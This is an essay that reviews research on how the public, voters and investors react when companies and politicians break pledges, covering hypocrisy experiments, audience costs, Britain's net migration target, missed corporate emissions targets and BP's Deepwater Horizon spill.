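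In the final experiment, some people read that the company had made no progress on its "widely publicized" goals, and others read that it had spent over $3 million lobbying against limits on carbon emissions. The two reports raised perceived hypocrisy by similar amounts, and the difference was not statistically significant. With about 75 people in each of six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, it gives no sign that people readily excuse a company for poor results.

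The people who read about poor results had also seen charts from the company showing steady improvement. They may have concluded that the company had lied about its progress, which is worse than missing a target. No group saw a company that missed its goal and reported the failure itself. Outside the laboratory, people also have to work out what kind of failure occurred. When OpenAI's Superalignment team did not get the chips it was promised, a sympathetic observer could blame a shortage, while a hostile one could decide that the company had never meant to provide them.

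### Why a good reputation can make things worse

Lewin and Warren found that bad news raised a company's hypocrisy score more if the company had a good reputation, though they had expected a good reputation to protect it. They chose Clorox and Monsanto because they ranked 1st and 98th out of 100 in a poll on corporate reputations. News of poor results raised Clorox's hypocrisy score by 1.3 points and Monsanto's by 0.62. For news of lobbying, the increases were 1.27 and 0.52.

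People may have believed Clorox's report and felt deceived when the press contradicted it, while few believed Monsanto's. Dong and colleagues (2021) found a related pattern in how people judge individuals. When a competent person's actions didn't match their words, people were more likely to think the mismatch was intentional and self-interested, even if the competence was irrelevant to the matter.

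The result has other possible explanations. Monsanto started with worse ratings, so it had less room to fall, and Clorox could lose more and still end up better regarded. The study also used only one company of each kind, so any other difference between a maker of household cleaners and a maker of pesticides and genetically modified seeds could have affected the result. Lewin and Warren acknowledge that an earlier analysis of real customer satisfaction found that a strong reputation softened the damage. A developer known for caution may lose more than its rivals from the same breach, but the evidence for this is thin.

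### Broken, kept and exceeded promises

If breaking a promise hurts a company, it might promise little and deliver more. Gneezy and Epley (2014), in *Worth Keeping but Not Exceeding*, found that exceeding a promise earns little more credit than keeping it. Their studies used imagined promises, promises people remembered, and real promises staged for the research.

Chicago Booth's *You Are a Work in Progress* describes one of the staged promises. Sixty students earned money for each puzzle solved, up to 40, but did not have time to finish them all. Each had a partner who promised to solve 10 and who, on the researchers' secret instructions, solved 5, 10 or 15. Students valued a kept promise more than a broken one, but the 5 extra puzzles made them no happier, even though they were paid per puzzle. They also thought partners who solved 15 had worked no harder than those who solved 10.

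A chart in Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* shows the same asymmetry on a happiness scale from −5 to 5. People rated how they felt at the time as about −3 for a broken promise, 4 for a kept one and 3 for an exceeded one. Looking back, they gave ratings of −2, 3 and 3.5.

Gneezy and Epley's final experiment suggested that people overvalue kept promises rather than undervalue exceeded ones. Keeping a promise seems to earn extra credit beyond the value of what was delivered, which is a reason to make promises one can keep. But Gneezy told Time that promises are "not merely expectations", and that people are happier when someone exceeds an expectation. A company that expects to do much better than a modest pledge might therefore get more credit by making no pledge and exceeding people's expectations.

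A writer at Big Think objected that the measures were vague and that imagined or remembered promises between friends may reveal little about real life. The puzzle experiment partly addresses this because its promises were real, but a promise from one person to another is still very different from a corporate announcement. Many people who hear about a company's pledge aren't relying on it for anything, as someone promised 10 puzzles by a partner would be.

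### What a company can do after the accusation

Apologies usually help a company that has done wrong, and crisis-management researchers have long recommended them. But *When apologies backfire* (Grappi, Barbarossa and colleagues, 2024) found in three experiments that an apology made consumers' reactions worse when a non-governmental organisation (NGO), such as a campaign group, had exposed the misconduct. Consumers saw the apologising company as more deceptive and less consistent.

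The researchers' explanation is that the public trusts NGOs far more than companies, so people take an NGO's evidence seriously and find it hard to reconcile with the company's expressions of regret. After an NGO exposed a company, conservatives thought the company more deceptive if it apologised, while liberals did not.

Grappi and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments on what makes an apology work:

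- Apologies work better when the company explicitly accepts responsibility, and people think them more sincere when they cost the company something.
- Combining an apology with a remedy worked better than offering either alone or staying silent.
- Apologies work better for mild offences and for companies with good reputations.
- If a failure involves a whole industry, apologising can increase the damage to a single company's reputation. The 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed five garment factories, is an example of such a crisis.

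The evidence conflicts on whether it matters who caused the problem. One study found that apologising worked better than denial when the cause was external, while another found that apologies helped share prices when the company was responsible. The studies used different measures, so both results could be right.

This research is mostly about misconduct in general, such as offensive advertising or mistreatment of workers, so its findings may not apply to broken pledges. When a company apologizes for missing a target, it often sets a new one, and people who have just seen it break one promise have reason to doubt the next. A company that pays for a remedy immediately avoids this problem.

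A company can also disclose a failure before anyone else does. The honest hypocrites were forgiven because they volunteered the truth, so a company that confesses only after a journalist has the documents can't expect the same treatment. Lewin and Warren call for experiments on whether self-disclosure reduces perceived hypocrisy in companies. They cite one finding that consumers respond better when a company with a weak reputation discloses its own bad news.

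### Would silence have been safer?

Of these experiments, Jordan and colleagues' study of honest hypocrites comes closest to comparing a broken pledge with a silent failure, because it included people who did wrong and said nothing. It suggests that people judge wrongdoers more harshly for misleading statements than for silence, and that admitting the failing removes the extra blame. The study used stories about individuals, but if the result also held for companies, almost any chance of keeping a pledge would justify making it, provided the company fully admitted any failure.

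The evidence on companies is less direct, because in four of Lewin and Warren's six studies everyone saw the company's favourable claims and only some people then saw the bad news. The difference between the groups therefore combines the damage from the bad news itself with any extra damage from its contradicting those claims. For example, someone who had never heard of Caterpillar's environmental mission might also think less of the company for spending $16 million on political lobbying, much of it to block climate action.

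Lewin and Warren argue that people were punishing hypocrisy, not just reacting to bad news. They rely on mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case perceived hypocrisy. The method can't settle the question here, because the researchers randomly assigned the news but not the perception. People who dislike a company for its lobbying will probably also disagree that it "keeps its promises", so the estimated effect of hypocrisy would include some of the effect of plain disapproval. A group that read only the bad news would have provided a direct test.

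Their other two studies came closer. The 338 students compared two companies with equally bad press. One had issued a glowing report, and the other a frank one that admitted its faults. Most students preferred the frank company, and many explained that it was honest or was not lying. However, both companies had issued reports, so the students were not comparing a boastful company with a silent one. Some students preferred the company with the glowing report, and about half of the 86 whose explanations the researchers analysed said that some sign of improvement was better than none.

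In the study with 185 Americans, the researchers combined the groups into "conflicting" and "not conflicting". This removed the chance to compare how people react to the same bad press after a good company report and after a bad one. The conflicting category also included people who saw a company criticise its own record while *Forbes* praised it, which is nearly the opposite of hypocrisy. This may be one reason the difference in ratings was only about half a point.

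The company made a statement in both of the orders that Wagner and colleagues compared, so their comparison isolates timing well. It can show that speaking early is worse than speaking late, but because it included no silent company, it can't show how either compares with never speaking. In Gneezy and Epley's puzzle experiment, every partner had promised 10 puzzles. Students might have been grateful for 5 puzzles from a partner who had promised nothing, but the experiment did not test this.

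So it is reasonable to expect a contradicted claim to harm a company more than the conduct alone would, especially if the claim was misleading when the company made it. These experiments do not show how much more, and they provide even less evidence about sincere pledges that fail later.

### From ratings to behaviour

Invented companies give researchers control, because participants have no prior opinion of a company like Nova. But participants then know only what the company claims and what the press reports, so the contradiction is hard to miss. A real customer also knows the product, the price and the alternatives. *When the Private and the Public Self Don't Align* (Demasi and Voegtlin, 2022) disputes the usual assumption that inconsistent information always makes a company look hypocritical, and argues that the reaction also depends on the reader's moral identity.

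Participants typically read the claim and the contradiction in a single sitting, whereas years may pass between a real pledge and its failure. Many people will have forgotten the promise by then, though a persistent campaign could keep reminding them of it. The press reports in these experiments also left little doubt about what the company had done. With an unverified pledge, people may see only anonymous complaints and a company denial, and the experiments offer little guidance on how people react in that case.

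On the whole, these studies measure attitudes that might lead to backlash rather than backlash itself. Most of the outcomes were stated intentions, such as to boycott a company or invest less of an imaginary pension in it, and participants gave up nothing by stating them. The social media results have a further weakness, because most people who read about a company in real life write nothing about it. In the study with 185 Americans, the researchers had asked 261 people to write a post and dropped those who left it blank or wrote something unusable.

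Evidence on employees comes closer to actual behaviour. *Scrooge Posing as Mother Teresa* examined companies that do more for outside causes than for their own staff. In a survey of 3,410 employees, this imbalance was associated with stronger perceptions of hypocrisy, more emotional exhaustion and a greater wish to leave. In a separate dataset of 1,902 observations, it was also associated with higher actual turnover. However, these companies had not necessarily broken a promise, and employees may leave because their employer treats them badly. *Pretension of Morality* tested unkept moral pledges in an experiment. Retail employees identified with a company's pledges more than consumers did, and saw more hypocrisy when the company failed to follow through.

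## How voters judge leaders who break their promises

Few experiments on company pledges include a company that says nothing, so most cannot show whether making a pledge is worse than staying silent. Political scientists have come closer to an answer by studying leaders who threaten another country and then back down.

### Empty threats

James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models an international crisis in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses public support, and this "audience cost" grows as the public confrontation goes on. Fearon thought leaders could benefit from this risk. Nobody would believe their threats if they could back down without consequence, but a leader who stands to lose support has a reason to mean what they say. By the same logic, some risk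 of backlash makes a reform pledge more believable.

Audience costs are hard to measure from historical cases, because leaders who expect severe public disapproval for backing down avoid making threats. Michael Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) avoided this problem by using survey experiments. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the American president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to send troops and then sent none.

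The United States sends no troops in either version of the scenario, so the difference in approval measures the effect of the empty threat. Tomz found that approval was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,226 Americans recruited online in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). They added presidents who promised to stay out and then went in. Some of the presidents who changed course said that they had new information about America's interests and that military experts agreed with the change. The table shows the share of people who approved of how the president handled the crisis.

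| What the president did beforehand | Sent no troops | Sent troops |
|---|---|---|
| Said the United States would stay out | 51% | 41% |
| Threatened to use force | 29% | 53% |
| Said the opposite, then cited new information | 65% | 51% |

Presidents who sent no troops scored 22 points lower if they had threatened to send them. Those who did send troops scored 12 points lower if they had promised to stay out. Levy and colleagues suggest that people could more easily hold the threat against the president because it named the event that would trigger it, whereas they may have heard "stay out" as "stay out for now".

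A president who dropped a threat and cited new information scored 14 points higher than one who had never made the threat. But experts endorsed the decision only when the president had changed course, and people might have liked staying out just as much if experts had endorsed it from the start. The result therefore doesn't show that a leader gains by making a threat and then finding a reason to drop it.

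In these experiments, the president who stayed out had said so in advance, and therefore kept a promise. If people give credit for that, the 22-point gap overstates the loss compared with saying nothing. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) instead used a baseline leader who made no threat. In that study, 1,404 Americans estimated how the people of an invented country would judge their own leader in a dispute over an American military base. Their estimates of the leader's approval were 28.6 points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. The gap is large even with a silent baseline, although the respondents were guessing at other people's reactions.

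### Disliking the threat or the retreat

Some people disapprove of a leader who threatens war, whether or not the leader carries out the threat. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) call this disapproval a belligerence cost and separate it from the cost of being inconsistent. The usual experiments combine the two costs because they compare a president who stays out of a conflict with one who threatens force and then backs down. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that these experiments may exaggerate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the relative size of the two costs depends on whose support the leader needs.

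A pledge of reform can similarly lose a leader support. A minister who promises to close coal mines may lose miners' votes on the day of the announcement. If the mines stay open, researchers surveying voters could mistake that loss for anger at a broken promise.

In Levy and colleagues' experiment, presidents who promised restraint and then sent troops were less popular than those who had threatened force from the beginning. Inconsistency seems a likelier reason here than dislike of belligerence, since the less popular presidents had made no threat.

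Researchers disagree about why inconsistency bothers people. Levy and colleagues found that worry about whether other countries would believe America's future promises mattered most, and that views of the president's competence had a smaller and less consistent effect. Nomikos and Sambanis reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), they found that people care more about whether a leader seems competent than about the nation's reputation, and that earlier research had overestimated audience costs. The disagreement matters in practice because a leader who looks incompetent might recover by showing that the change of course was sensible, but that would do less to reassure people who worry that nobody will believe the next promise.

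### Leaders who leave themselves a way out

Survey respondents read about a clear threat followed by a clear retreat, which seldom happens in real crises. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) examined crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any audience costs.

One reason is that leaders avoid committing themselves. Snyder and Borghard cite an earlier study of twentieth-century crises that found no threats that created a new commitment for the leader. Leaders warned of "grave consequences" and left the time, place and trigger vague. When they issued a plain ultimatum, they almost always intended to fight.

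Leaders can also justify a retreat by arguing that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, that a concession elsewhere had removed the need to act, or that a token gesture, such as boycotting the Olympics, had carried out the threat. Their audience may be glad to accept the excuse. Snyder and Borghard found that the public cares more about the policy than about whether it matches what the leader said. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where audience costs did appear, the public had usually wanted a hard line before the leader said anything.

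The historical evidence and the experiments conflict less than they seem to. The experiments estimate how much support a leader would lose by breaking a firm promise without explanation. The historical cases show that leaders rarely do this, perhaps partly because they expect to lose support. A company that publishes a pledge with an exact number and date gives up much of the vagueness that protects presidents.

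### Broken election pledges

Election pledges resemble corporate pledges more than military threats do, because they promise a policy to the people who will judge the result. *Asymmetric Accountability* (Naurin, Soroka and Markwat, 2019) reports two online experiments in Sweden that used real pledges, one with 13,000 people at the start of a government's term and one with 10,000 in the middle. Broken pledges often affected people's view of the government more than kept ones did.

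Keeping a pledge could even reduce overall support, because non-supporters' opinion of the government fell by more than supporters' opinion rose. The researchers suggest that this helps explain why governments tend to lose popularity in office. They anger opponents if they keep a divisive pledge and disappoint supporters if they break it.

This doesn't show that the government would have been better off making no promises. Opponents of a tax rise would probably resent it just as much if nobody had announced it before the election. Markwat similarly concluded in a doctoral thesis, *Pledge-based accountability* (2021), that most voters care whether governments break promises, but care more whether decisions match their own preferences.

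Party loyalty complicates the picture further. Bonilla's working paper *Promises Kept, Promises Broken, and Those Caught in the Middle* (2022) describes an experiment on immigration with 237 Democrats and 140 Republicans. Each read about an invented official from their own party or the other one. Republican officials had promised to fund a border wall, and Democratic officials had promised to fight it. Almost three years later, the official had done one of three things:

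- kept the promise;
- failed over the wall, but taken other steps on immigration and gone on arguing for the original position;
- failed over the wall, taken no other steps and stopped mentioning the subject.

People liked an official from their own party less if the official had failed and then said nothing more about it. But they liked one who had failed and kept trying about as much as one who had succeeded. Nothing an official from the other party did clearly changed how much people liked them. Each version had only about 60 readers, so the experiment could have missed small differences. Democrats would also have little reason to think worse of a Republican for failing to build a wall.

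The results also depend on what researchers ask. In *The Influence of Partisanship on Assessments of Promise Fulfillment and Accountability*, Bonilla reports that people considered promise-keeping when asked about accountability, but not when asked whether they approved of the official. Someone can recognise that a politician broke a promise and still support them. A survey that asks only whether a leader kept their word can therefore overstate the political damage.

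In *When Do Broken Campaign Promises Matter?*, Zoizner and Amsalem (2025) ran four experiments in two countries, with 7,030 participants in total. Learning about a broken promise lowered people's opinion of a leader's record on that issue but had little effect on their opinion of the leader's overall performance. It also had limited effect on people who already had strong views about the leader.

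They found that people made excuses for promises broken by leaders on their own side but not for those broken by the other side. In Bonilla's experiment, by contrast, only officials from the respondent's own party lost favour. *Is There a Trump Effect?* found that Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for an empty threat. The subject of the promise might explain some of these differences. Opponents of a border wall have no reason to mind when a politician fails to build one, while people in both parties may dislike seeing their country's threats ignored. For now, there is no reliable way to predict whether a leader's supporters or opponents will react more strongly to a broken promise.

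None of these election experiments shows how voters would have judged the same failure if the leader had made no promise, so the experiments on military threats remain the better evidence on that point.

### When someone else stands in the way

Voters may be more forgiving of a broken promise when the politician could not have kept it alone. A party in a coalition government, for example, often needs its partners' consent. *Election Pledges in Multiparty Governments* (Ylisalo, Matthieß and colleagues, 2025) tested this in spring 2024 with 2,269 people in Finland and 1,359 in Germany.

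Each person read six short scenarios about an invented party that had joined a coalition and failed to carry out a pledge. The pledges were divisive ones that a real party might have made, such as banning fur farming in Finland or introducing a motorway speed limit in Germany. A table listed the party's circumstances, which the researchers varied at random: how many parties were in government, whether they disagreed about the pledge, whether the party held the office of prime minister or chancellor, whether it ran the relevant ministry, and whether the pledge was in the coalition agreement. People then rated how acceptable the failure was, from 0 to 10.

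The average rating was 4.72 in Finland and 4.13 in Germany, so people did not condemn every unfulfilled pledge. In both countries they were more forgiving if the coalition partners disagreed about the pledge, if another party led the government, or if the coalition agreement left the pledge out. Disagreement among the partners raised the rating by 1.1 points in Finland but only 0.14 in Germany. Finns were also more forgiving of small parties and of parties that did not run the relevant ministry. The researchers suggest that Finns, who are used to broad coalitions of four or more parties, may see compromise as a normal part of governing.

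People who wanted the policy were less willing to accept its failure, by about 2.2 points in Finland and 0.9 in Germany. But they generally made at least as much allowance for the obstacles as people who opposed it. The main exception was in Germany, where supporters of a pledge cared less than opponents about whether it was in the coalition agreement. Ylisalo and colleagues had expected opponents to make more allowance, because they would welcome any excuse for dropping the policy.

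Before the 2025 German election, the researchers repeated the German experiment and asked people how likely they were to vote for the party. The obstacles still affected people's answers, though the effect was generally smaller.

Voters seem to judge parties more harshly in real elections than in the experiment. Ylisalo and colleagues cite research showing that voters often punish junior coalition parties more than senior ones, even though junior parties find it harder to keep their pledges. Another study they cite found that the penalty for unfulfilled pledges did not depend on the type of government. One likely reason for the difference is that the researchers told participants exactly what had stood in the party's way. In real elections, voters may not know who blocked a pledge, and they hear the explanation from a politician with an interest in shifting the blame. The researchers also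 avoided calling the pledges "broken", a word that a party's opponents would probably use.

The experiment suggests that a company dependent on rivals or suppliers would get less blame for breaking a promise, but still some, if people could see what stopped it. Coalition partners are an unusually good excuse because everyone knows they can block a law. A company that says its competitors made it break a promise may have more trouble proving it.

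### Britain's net migration target

In its 2010 manifesto, the British Conservative Party pledged to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands", a number that governments only partly control. Net migration is the number of people who move to a country for at least a year minus the number who leave. It was then about 250,000 a year and had last been below 100,000 in the 1990s. In 2011 the prime minister, David Cameron, repeated the promise with the words "No ifs. No buts."

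The government limited visas for people from outside the European Union by capping skilled work visas, closing a scheme that let foreign graduates stay on to work, and setting a minimum income for people bringing in a foreign spouse. But EU citizens had a right to live and work in Britain, and no government could order Britons to emigrate. A strong economy would attract more people and make the target harder to hit.

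Net migration first fell to about 150,000 in the year to September 2012, by the estimates of the time, then rose to 333,000 in 2015. Free movement within the EU explains only part of the failure. The Office for National Statistics put net migration from outside the EU in 2015 at 188,000, so the government would have missed its target even if net migration from the EU had been zero. Ministers could have reduced the non-EU figure further, but only by turning away students, workers and relatives whom universities, employers and families wanted.

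Outsiders could check the pledge, though not precisely. The statistics office published new figures every three months, so newspapers could regularly report that the government was not on track to meet it. The figures came mainly from interviews with a small sample of travellers at ports and airports, and in 2013 a parliamentary committee criticised the government for relying on them. After comparing its figures with the 2011 census, the office added 346,000 to its estimate of net migration over the previous decade. If net migration had come close to 100,000, nobody could have been sure whether the government had kept its pledge.

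The Conservatives governed until 2015 in a coalition with the Liberal Democrats. Vince Cable, the Liberal Democrat business secretary, said publicly that the target was Conservative policy and not part of the coalition agreement. Finnish and German respondents treated both circumstances as mitigating. But the prime minister was a Conservative, and the party also ran the Home Office, which is in charge of immigration.

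Missing the net migration target did no obvious immediate electoral damage. In February 2015, three months before a general election, new figures showed net migration at 298,000, higher than when Cameron took office. The Conservatives still increased their share of the vote slightly and won a majority. The UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the EU and cut immigration, rose from 3% of the vote to nearly 13%, but many of its voters would have objected to net migration of 298,000 even without a target.

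The Liberal Democrats suffered much more, falling from 23% to 8%. Their candidates had signed a pledge in 2010 to vote against any increase in university tuition fees, but about half of the party's MPs then voted to let universities charge up to £9,000 a year. Many supporters also resented the coalition itself, so the fees can't account for the whole loss. But the party had a weaker excuse than the Conservatives had for migration, because MPs decide how they vote.

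The migration pledge did more obvious harm during the 2016 referendum on EU membership. The 333,000 figure came out four weeks before the vote, while Cameron was campaigning to stay in. Boris Johnson and Michael Gove, two leading Conservatives on the other side, wrote in an open letter that the target was unachievable inside the EU and that the failure to meet it was "corrosive of public trust". This turned Cameron's best excuse for missing the target into an argument for leaving. Leave won by 52% to 48%, and Cameron resigned. Immigration would have been a major issue in the campaign with or without the target, so nobody can say how many votes the broken promise changed, but it did give Cameron's opponents an official number to measure him against.

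The political scientist Christina Boswell studied British immigration targets in *The Double Life of Targets in Public Policy* (2015) and the book *Manufacturing Political Trust* (2018). She argues that governments use targets both to manage officials and to show voters that they are serious. Politicians whom voters distrust hope a number will make their promises more believable, because anyone can see whether they have met it.

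A target for managing officials should be achievable with the powers they have, but one meant to impress voters should be simple and ambitious. It should also describe the result voters care about, which officials may have little control over. "Tens of thousands" was easy to remember and sounded like a clean break with the previous government. A cap on work visas would have been much easier to deliver, but it would have done little to satisfy people who wanted fewer arrivals overall. Boswell doubts that targets produce the trust politicians want from them, and in this case each quarterly release of the figures drew attention to the failure.

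Dropping the target was also awkward because it would have looked like giving up on lower immigration. In 2017, a newspaper edited by George Osborne, Cameron's former finance minister, claimed that no senior member of the cabinet supported the pledge in private. Theresa May still kept it in that year's manifesto. The government had not met the target in nine years when Johnson abandoned it after becoming prime minister in 2019. His manifesto promised only that overall numbers would come down.

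The period after the Conservatives dropped their numerical target for net migration is the nearest thing to a test of governing without one. Under new visa rules that Johnson's government introduced after Britain left the EU, net migration rose to more than 900,000 in the year to June 2023. The Conservatives lost heavily in 2024, and Reform UK, which wanted much lower immigration, took 14% of the vote. The Conservatives had many other troubles by then, and they had still promised a reduction, so voters could see that they had broken a promise even without a target. But abandoning the target clearly didn't protect them from anger about immigration.

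## What happens to companies that miss public targets

Few company targets get the regular public scrutiny that Britain's migration target did. Many companies promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) checked how those targets turned out and whether anyone reacted to the failures.

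### How 1,041 emissions targets ended

The data came from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which sends companies an annual questionnaire about their emissions. Jiang and colleagues kept targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions (Scope 1) or of the emissions from the energy it buys (Scope 2). That left 1,041 companies, whose direct emissions were about 5% of the world's total. They sorted the companies by what each last reported to CDP.

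| Outcome | What the company reported | Companies | Issued a press release on the outcome | Press covered the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | Full progress, or a status of "achieved" | 633 | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | In 2021, that it had fallen short | 88 | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | Nothing about the target by 2021, having never reported meeting it | 320 | 0 | 0 |

A company with several targets counted as failed if it missed any of them. The researchers left out companies that had stopped answering CDP altogether, because an event such as a merger might explain their silence.

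When 2020 arrived, the Finnish airline Finnair did not mention its target for that year in its financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

Some companies probably dropped a target because they had adopted a tougher one, and others because they were going to miss it. Where the target was a fixed quantity of emissions, the researchers compared it with the company's actual emissions in 2020 and found that 63% of those companies would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320 companies that dropped targets, about 200 more would have missed, bringing the total to about 290 rather than 88. The pandemic is a poor explanation for most of the dropped targets, because only 15% of them disappeared in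 2020.

### Looking for a penalty

The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the shortfall. Sixteen used plain words such as "missed" or "failed". In the other ten, readers had to compare the target with the result to see it.

The three failures that reached the press were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted them in their reports. Journalists seem to have relied on these admissions rather than checking independently. The researchers searched headlines up to the end of 2021 for particular combinations of words, so they would have overlooked an article that mentioned a missed target only in the body. But the same search found coverage of successes at 48 companies.

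Jiang and colleagues then looked for four kinds of penalty:

- an unusual fall in the share price over three days, around the release of CDP's data, the company's own report or any news coverage;
- more environmental proposals from shareholders, for American companies only;
- a more negative tone in news and other commentary on the company's environmental record;
- lower environmental scores from two rating providers, MSCI and Refinitiv.

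The last three tests compared how companies that missed their targets fared in 2021, relative to earlier years, with how companies that met them did. None of the four tests showed a statistically significant penalty overall. The main exception was that MSCI gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets. Further tests suggested that neither the pandemic nor earlier news about progress explained the lack of reaction.

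By contrast, companies benefited from announcing targets. The press covered 89 companies when they announced their 2020 targets and 51 when the targets ended. After the announcements, the long-term tone of coverage improved and both providers raised the companies' environmental scores, but share prices did not move.

A company that gains by announcing a target and loses nothing by missing it has an incentive to pledge, however poor its chances of delivering. Jiang and colleagues call this a possible "free lunch". Some of the higher scores may have rewarded real work that began along with the target, so the gain from the announcement alone may be smaller than it looks. The researchers also found that companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental records. They suggest that these companies had noticed that nobody was checking, though the first companies to adopt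 a green practice are likely to be greener anyway.

### Forgiveness or ignorance

People may have known about the failures and not minded, or they may never have heard of them. We can tell which only by looking at failures that people did hear about, and there are very few. Kraft Heinz and FedEx each had a missed target reported in a headline. From the day before the article to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's did 4.2% worse. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases prove little, since large companies' shares can move that much for many reasons, but they fit better with people not having heard of the other failures than with people not minding them.

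If companies go unpunished because people don't know they missed their targets, then admitting a miss exposes them to punishment, as Jiang and colleagues point out. This need not contradict the experiments in which people forgave hypocrites who admitted their failings. Readers in those experiments always knew about the wrongdoing, whereas a company's own admission may be the only way anyone finds out.

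Ignorance is a weaker explanation for investors' lack of reaction, because CDP gave its investor subscribers the 2020 results on 11 October 2021 and share prices still did not change in response. Share prices had not risen when companies announced the targets either, so investors may never have thought the targets affected what a company was worth.

The tests could also have missed a real penalty. Suppose a company's three-day return typically differs by about 3 percentage points from the return predicted from the market's movement. The average for 88 companies would have a standard error of about 0.3 points (3/√88), so the test would reliably detect only an average fall of at least about 0.9 points. A half-point fall, which would cost a $50 billion company $250 million, could easily go undetected.

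The test of shareholder proposals is much weaker, because only 16 of the 88 companies that missed their targets were American. If missing a target doubled a company's yearly chance of receiving a proposal from 5% to 10%, the expected number of proposals among 16 companies would rise from 0.8 to 1.6, and the chance of seeing none would still be nearly one in five.

The data on penalties also end in 2021, within months of the companies reporting their results, and they do not cover customers or employees. They suggest that a large, immediate reaction from investors or rating agencies is unlikely, but they would not show a slower reaction or one from staff who had believed in the target.

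### The targets that come due next

More companies now have public climate targets that they could miss. *Emission Impossible*, Jones's 2026 report for the business research group The Conference Board, found that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025. Among those with a target for direct emissions, 58% reported that these emissions had stayed flat or risen since 2021. The figure was 62% for emissions by suppliers and customers (Scope 3) and 40% for emissions from purchased electricity, which companies can reduce on paper by buying renewable energy certificates.

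As Jones notes, these figures do not prove that a company will miss its target. The company may have made its cuts before 2021, or be waiting for a new plant to open. But only 24% of the sustainability executives the group polled were confident about most of their targets, and 55% named cost or competition for capital as a likely reason to adjust or delay one. AI data centres compete for the same money and clean power, and Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity rose 34% in 2025.

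About seven in ten S&P 500 companies had an independent firm review their direct and electricity emissions data in 2024. The firm checks whether the numbers are sound, so a company can pass the review while falling far behind its target. Someone still has to compare the emissions with the target and make the result public.

### Whether a good name protects or exposes

An oil spill is harder to overlook than a missed emissions target. From 2000 to 2008, the oil company BP advertised itself under the slogan "Beyond Petroleum", with a new sun-shaped logo, and said it was dedicated to the environment. In a 2008 survey, a third of respondents considered BP a green brand, and it ranked as the greenest of the major oil companies. Two years later, a blowout sank the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and about 206 million gallons of oil leaked from BP's well.

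*Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2014) examined whether drivers punished BP for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and whether BP's earlier advertising reduced or increased the punishment. It compared BP petrol stations with stations in areas that had no BP. In the month after the spill, BP's prices fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the others, or up to 18% of a normal retail margin. Over the five months between the spill and the sealing of the well, the fall averaged 1.1 cents. Sales fell by 4.2% over the same period, although the sales data covered only drivers with fuel cards for business vehicles. Prices later recovered, but sales stayed lower.

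BP might have advertised most in places where people already liked it, which would make the advertising look more protective than it was. To address this, Barrage and colleagues used election schedules. Political advertisements crowd out commercial ones, so BP advertised less in areas with more elections for mayor, governor and senator during its campaign. The law sets election dates long in advance, so they should be unrelated to how local drivers would react to an oil spill.

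An extra $3.6 million of BP advertising in a local market reduced the fall in its petrol prices after the spill by an estimated 1.44 cents a gallon, enough to cancel the average fall. The advertising had no detectable effect on fuel-card sales. It seemed to protect prices most in areas with more hybrid cars and more support for environmental groups, where one might expect people to feel most deceived. BP's share of petrol stations also fell by about 6% after the spill in areas where it had advertised little, but not detectably elsewhere. That result is only suggestive, because BP and its competitors may have changed their marketing after the spill.

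This study comes closer to the right comparison than the emissions study does. Every driver saw the same spill, but some had heard more of BP's claims beforehand, and those claims left BP better off.

Barrage and colleagues suggest the advertising persuaded people that the spill was bad luck, although investigators traced it to mistakes by BP and its contractors. Shareholders may have reasoned similarly about other companies. Heflin and Wallace (2017) found in *The BP Oil Spill* that oil and gas companies drilling in American waters lost less value after the spill if they had disclosed more about their environmental practices.

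However, "Beyond Petroleum" was an aspirational slogan, which an accident does not plainly contradict. A company that promised a specific safety test and skipped it would find it harder to blame bad luck.

Activists react differently from drivers. *Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) used boycott data to test whether a responsible image protects a company from campaigners, and found that it attracts them. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, companies were more likely to face a boycott if they had a better reputation or had made more announcements about social responsibility in the previous six months.

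King and McDonnell offer two reasons why a good reputation might attract boycotts. A responsible image creates expectations that make bad conduct more noticeable, and a well-regarded target brings a cause more publicity. But campaigners seeking publicity would target a famous company even if it had promised nothing. Companies may also announce their good deeds because they expect a boycott, since campaigners often complain to them in private before calling one.

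The boycott and BP findings are compatible because a good reputation can make activists more likely to target a company but customers less likely to stop buying from it. If a good reputation doubled the yearly chance of a campaign from 5% to 10% but cut the resulting loss of sales from 6% to 2%, the expected yearly loss would fall from 0.3% of sales to 0.2%. If it cut the loss only to 4%, the expected loss would rise to 0.4%.

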